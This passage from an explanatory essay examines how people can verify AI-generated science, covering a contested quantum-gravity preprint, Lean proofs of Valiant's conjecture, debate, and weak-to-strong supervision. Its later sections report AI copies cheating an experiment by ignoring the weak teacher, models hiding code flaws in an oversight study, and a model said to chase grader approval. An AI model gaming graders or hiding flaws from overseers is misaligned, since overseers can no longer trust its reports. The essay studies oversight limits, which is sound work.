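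The mathematician Peter Woit of Columbia University said he had looked through thousands of papers with similar claims about quantum gravity and that none had held up, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*. That record is a good reason to expect this paper to fail, but it would apply equally to a correct paper that nobody had read yet. 张 (2026) reports in *AI辅助提出量子引力新框架引争议* that the astrophysicist Hontas Farmer found overlaps with earlier work and no new predictions to test. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri thought the preprint made some progress, but doubted that a similar paper would have attracted this much attention before AI.

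Both sides have an interest in the outcome. OpenAI paid for the computing, and Oppenheim supports a rival theory, as Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* points out. But anyone who knows the field can check Oppenheim's technical objections. The preprint covers only space without matter, and Chandrasekaran claims only "strong evidence" that its causal diamonds contain any allowed states at all, which is an important step. Based on what is public so far, his proposal may contain useful results, but he has not shown that it is a quantum theory of gravity.

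### Why Lean can't settle it

In Lean, a step with strong evidence but no proof is still a "sorry", the gap that the checkers looked for in the Riemann files. Somebody could in principle fill the preprint's gaps and write the whole argument in Lean, but that would show only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, not that the assumptions are true of our universe.

Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) illustrates this with general relativity. Einstein's theory accounted for a drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds per century, which astronomers had known about for decades. It also predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by twice as much as a Newtonian estimate gives, and expeditions confirmed this during the eclipse of 1919. The starlight prediction is stronger evidence for the theory because nobody knew the answer beforehand. Chandrasekaran's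 entropy formula is more like the Mercury result, since it matches something already known. String theory and loop quantum gravity can also reproduce its main term, at least for some black holes, so the formula can't show which approach is right.

New predictions would be hard to test, because quantum effects of gravity should become strong at energies around 10^19 billion electronvolts per particle, about a million billion times what the Large Hadron Collider reaches.

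A formal proof can also be sound when the description of it is wrong. OpenAI produced a 1,147-page manuscript on Yang–Mills theories, the kind that describe the forces inside atomic nuclei, and formalised claims from it in Lean. OpenAI described one part as proving the existence of "a unified completion of the Standard Model", the current theory of particles. Woit replies in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that this part contains no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles mass. If he is right, checking the proof in Lean could not have exposed the problem.

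Some theoretical physics is easier to judge. In early 2026 four physicists used OpenAI's models on a precise question about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. One model proposed an answer and another proved it in 12 hours. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), the physicists then spent a week breaking down the solution, checking it by hand and writing the paper. One of them, Andrew Strominger, had not been sure he could solve the problem without unlimited time. The question had a definite answer within an established theory, so experts could check the solution even though they might never have found it themselves.

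Peer review offers less protection when a paper's central idea is wrong. In December 2025 a respected journal published a physics article based on an idea from GPT-5, and Oppenheim then concluded that the idea was wrong. *Theoretical Physics Slop* quotes his warning about papers that pass review "because they look technically correct".

Chandrasekaran seems to agree that people still have to judge such work. In October he said that in his research he chooses the question and the physical assumptions, agents work through calculations and alternatives, and he decides whether the answers matter. According to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026), he said that results that can't be formally checked need human judgement.

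### VP and VNP: checked steps, unchecked meaning

Two days before the gravity preprint appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs of a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. The proofs came out about six hours apart (РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*).

The conjecture compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, or matrix. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Both formulas grow quickly with the size of the matrix. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* gives the example of a 13 by 13 matrix, where each has more than six billion terms. A shortcut called Gaussian elimination finds the determinant with only about 740 multiplications and divisions. It works because the minus signs make most of the terms cancel. Nobody has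 found a comparable shortcut for the permanent.

VP is, roughly, the class of formulas that can be calculated with a reasonably small number of additions and multiplications, and it includes the determinant. VNP contains VP and includes the permanent. Valiant conjectured that the two classes differ, which would mean that the permanent can't be calculated with so few operations.

Anthropic's proof, which names Claude as its only author, consists of a paper of about 70 pages and some 73,000 lines of Lean (kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*). Three independently written checkers accepted the Lean proof, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*. But Anthropic's documentation says no human mathematician has checked it. The paper adds that the match between the formal statements and the intended claims "was judged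 only by AI readers" (quoted in VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days*, 2026).

A small mistake in a definition could matter a great deal. In 1982 Mark Jerrum and Marc Snir proved that the permanent has no efficient shortcut if subtraction is forbidden. If the definition of a calculation in the Lean files left out negative numbers, the theorem would only repeat that result, and the checkers would still accept it. In a number system where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to calculate. To cover such systems, the paper also uses a different formula, based on round trips through a network.

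Mathematicians had written and vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before there was a proof. For the gravity paper, they still have to examine the definitions, but these are a small part of the 73,000 lines, and experts in the field can read them. Somebody could also use Lean to prove whether Anthropic's definitions are equivalent to OpenAI's. If they are, the statement is wrong only if both companies made the same mistake.

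### When checking is easier than producing

Valiant's conjecture is related to P versus NP, the best-known question about checking. This is the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Nearly all computer scientists expect the answer to be no.

Factorising large numbers shows why. In 2020 a team split a 250-digit number into its two prime factors, a computation that would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. A computer can confirm the result in a tiny fraction of a second by multiplying the factors. A completed sudoku and a proof in Lean are also much easier to check than to produce. In all three cases, the judge needs neither talent nor any idea of how the solver found the answer.

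Checking that a chess move is the best one is generally about as hard as finding it. A player can show that a move is good, but proving that no other move is better generally means examining the alternatives, which is how the player would find the best move.

Policies are even harder to judge. Suppose an AI system recommends a health programme that it expects to reduce a disease from 10 cases per 1,000 people to 9. A trial would need roughly 150,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If the disease develops slowly, the result might take decades, and by then medicine may have changed too much for it to be useful. A long-term plan for a whole country is harder still to test, because it can only be tried on that one country. The judge has to rely on the argument for the plan, and a system much better at persuasion than the judge could make a bad argument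 convincing.

### Letting the strong models argue

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to help a weaker judge. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and the judge decides which one won. They hoped that exposing a false claim would be easier than defending it.

Suppose a model presents a calculation of 1,024 steps, far too long for the judge to follow, and its opponent says the result is wrong. The judge asks both for the value after 512 steps. If they disagree, the mistake is in the first half; otherwise it is in the second. After ten such questions only one step is left, and the judge can settle the dispute by checking that step, which is about a thousandth of the work.

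In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people who couldn't see a text answered questions about it correctly 88 per cent of the time after reading a debate between models that could see it, compared with 60 per cent without help. In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how well a chain of weaker models could supervise a much stronger one. With a gap of 400 Elo points in general ability, they put the chance of successful oversight at 51.7 per cent in debate and 10 per cent when the stronger model tried to hide a flaw in computer code. Debate did much better than the other methods, but it would still fail about half the time, which makes it a poor safeguard for important decisions.

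Debate also works only when an argument can be broken into steps small enough to judge. Two models debating the gravity preprint could probably help a physicist find an algebraic mistake, but they could argue indefinitely about whether the paper starts from the right assumptions.

### Catching contradictions

A judge who doesn't know the answer can still notice when a system contradicts itself. If a model gives a 60 per cent chance that a law will pass and, asked separately, a 50 per cent chance that it will fail, at least one forecast is wrong. Someone could sell the model a bet on each outcome, each paying $1 if it wins, for 60 and 50 cents. The seller would collect $1.10 and pay out $1 whether the law passed or failed.

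In 2023 Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr used such checks on a chess program far stronger than any person. It sometimes rated two positions very differently even though they were mirror images and therefore equally good. The researchers could prove that the program had made a mistake without being able to play nearly as well.

The gravity preprint's agreement with Sen's correction is a check of this kind. A different number would have pointed to a possible error. But a model that always gives the same wrong answer passes every consistency check, and a theorist who knows the expected number can, even without meaning to, keep revising a calculation until it gives that number.

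### A strong student with a weak teacher

If people become too weak to mark a system's work, they may still be able to train it with imperfect marks. Researchers rehearse this by letting a weak model label examples and training a stronger model on those labels. They then measure the share of the performance gap that the stronger model recovers:

recovered share = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

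"Weak" is the teacher's own score, and "ceiling" is the strong model's score when trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student scores 72 and the ceiling is 84, the recovered share is 12 of the 24 points, or half.

The student can beat its teacher because it has already learned a lot in earlier training, so the labels mainly need to identify the task. Random mistakes in the labels tend to cancel out. If a teacher is right on 60 per cent of yes-or-no questions and errs at random, the majority of 101 labels for equivalent questions is right about 98 per cent of the time. But if the teacher always gets a certain type of question wrong, more labels reinforce the mistake.

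In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model. With their best method, GPT-4 performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. It recovered much less of its full ability when it had to learn which chatbot answers people prefer.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had let copies of Claude Opus 4.6 search for better methods, using small open models as teacher and student. Two human researchers had recovered 23 per cent of the gap after a week, while the copies recovered 97 per cent after about 800 hours of combined work. The best method also recovered 94 per cent on mathematics problems but only 47 per cent on programming, and it did not significantly improve results when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4. Some copies cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak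 teacher.

Anthropic could catch this because it knew what the experiment was supposed to measure. It could also calculate the recovered share because it had the correct answers. For work that no person can judge, no one has the correct answers, so the ceiling in the formula can't be calculated.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

The best AI systems now often expose mistakes even in answers that people think are correct. The errors that Epoch AI found in 42 per cent of FrontierMath's problems are one example. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, is another. In February 2026 OpenAI reported on 138 of these problems that models often failed. In at least 82 of the 138 (59.4 per cent), the automatic tests rejected correct solutions. Those 82 are about a sixth of the whole set, so a model that scored above 84 per cent may have guessed or memorised what the faulty tests required.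 The audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

A few mistakes in a test's answer key hardly matter while models are weak. If 4 per cent of the key is wrong and a model gets half the questions wrong, nearly all the points it loses come from its own mistakes. Once the model gets only 2 per cent wrong, most of the points it loses come from mistakes in the key.

This nearly happened in physics. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) describes a test of 50 unpublished problems, each of which would take a world-class expert nearly a day. The physicists first marked several of Astra's answers wrong, then consulted other experts and found that the mistakes were in their own solutions. After the corrections, Astra had solved 49. If four correct answers had stayed marked wrong, its apparent error rate would have been 10 per cent instead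 of 2.

METR has a different problem with its time horizons. It has too few tasks that the best models fail. In both cases, better measurement depends on experts spending more time on each question. The physicists' experience is also encouraging, because their disagreement with Astra led them to the truth. But their problems had definite answers and used established methods, so the physicists could work out who was right.

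### Testing by use

Optimists reply that people successfully judge many things they couldn't produce. Passengers trust aeroplanes without understanding aerodynamics because the planes reach their destinations. Yudkowsky, who is not an optimist, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", as quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

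Such tests can check only part of OpenAI's next set of results. On 24 November it published a claim that the fastest possible way to multiply two n by n matrices takes a number of steps that grows like n^2.25, compared with n³ for the method taught in schools. For n = 10,000, that would be a billion steps instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors, which could be large enough to cancel the gain. Anyone with the algorithm can run it and compare the results, but no number of runs can confirm that nobody will ever find a faster method. People have to rely on the proof for that part of the claim. OpenAI also formalised the proof's main claims in Lean.

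Using a system is also a poor way to test for rare failures. To be 95 per cent sure that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 uses without a failure. This is practical for software, but not for a plan that a government can carry out only once, or when the first failure would be a catastrophe.

### Checkers with the same blind spots

The other optimistic reply is that AI can check AI. Oppenheim has already had several Claude agents examine the gravity preprint, and they reported more than a dozen problems. A physicist still has to decide which of these are real, but examining the flagged passages is much easier than examining all 83 pages. Using a model from another company was also sensible because Astra might have missed its own mistakes for the same reason it made them.

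Additional checkers, like additional agents in a team, help less if they make the same errors. If each model misses 20 per cent of serious mistakes, five models with independent errors would all miss a given mistake only 0.03 per cent of the time. But if half of what each model misses is a type of mistake that none of them can see, the five together miss about 10 per cent.

Real models share mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of tests, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, random errors would match only a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. This is worrying because people would want to use the most accurate models as checkers.

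Lean doesn't have this weakness. As Hindustan Times points out, Lean's proof checker follows strict logical rules, whereas AI models are statistical, so there is little reason to expect Lean to miss the same errors as Claude.

The problem gets worse when a system can submit many papers. If it submits 1,000 different bad papers, even a grader that wrongly approves only one bad paper in 100 will almost certainly approve at least one, and on average about ten. Training against such a grader has a similar effect, because it rewards whatever the grader approves. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one person's impression, but such training would be expected to produce this behavior.

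Researchers can measure some of these blind spots by planting mistakes in correct papers and counting how many the checkers find. They could also choose a team of checkers that miss different mistakes. But they can plant only the kinds of mistakes that people already know how to make.
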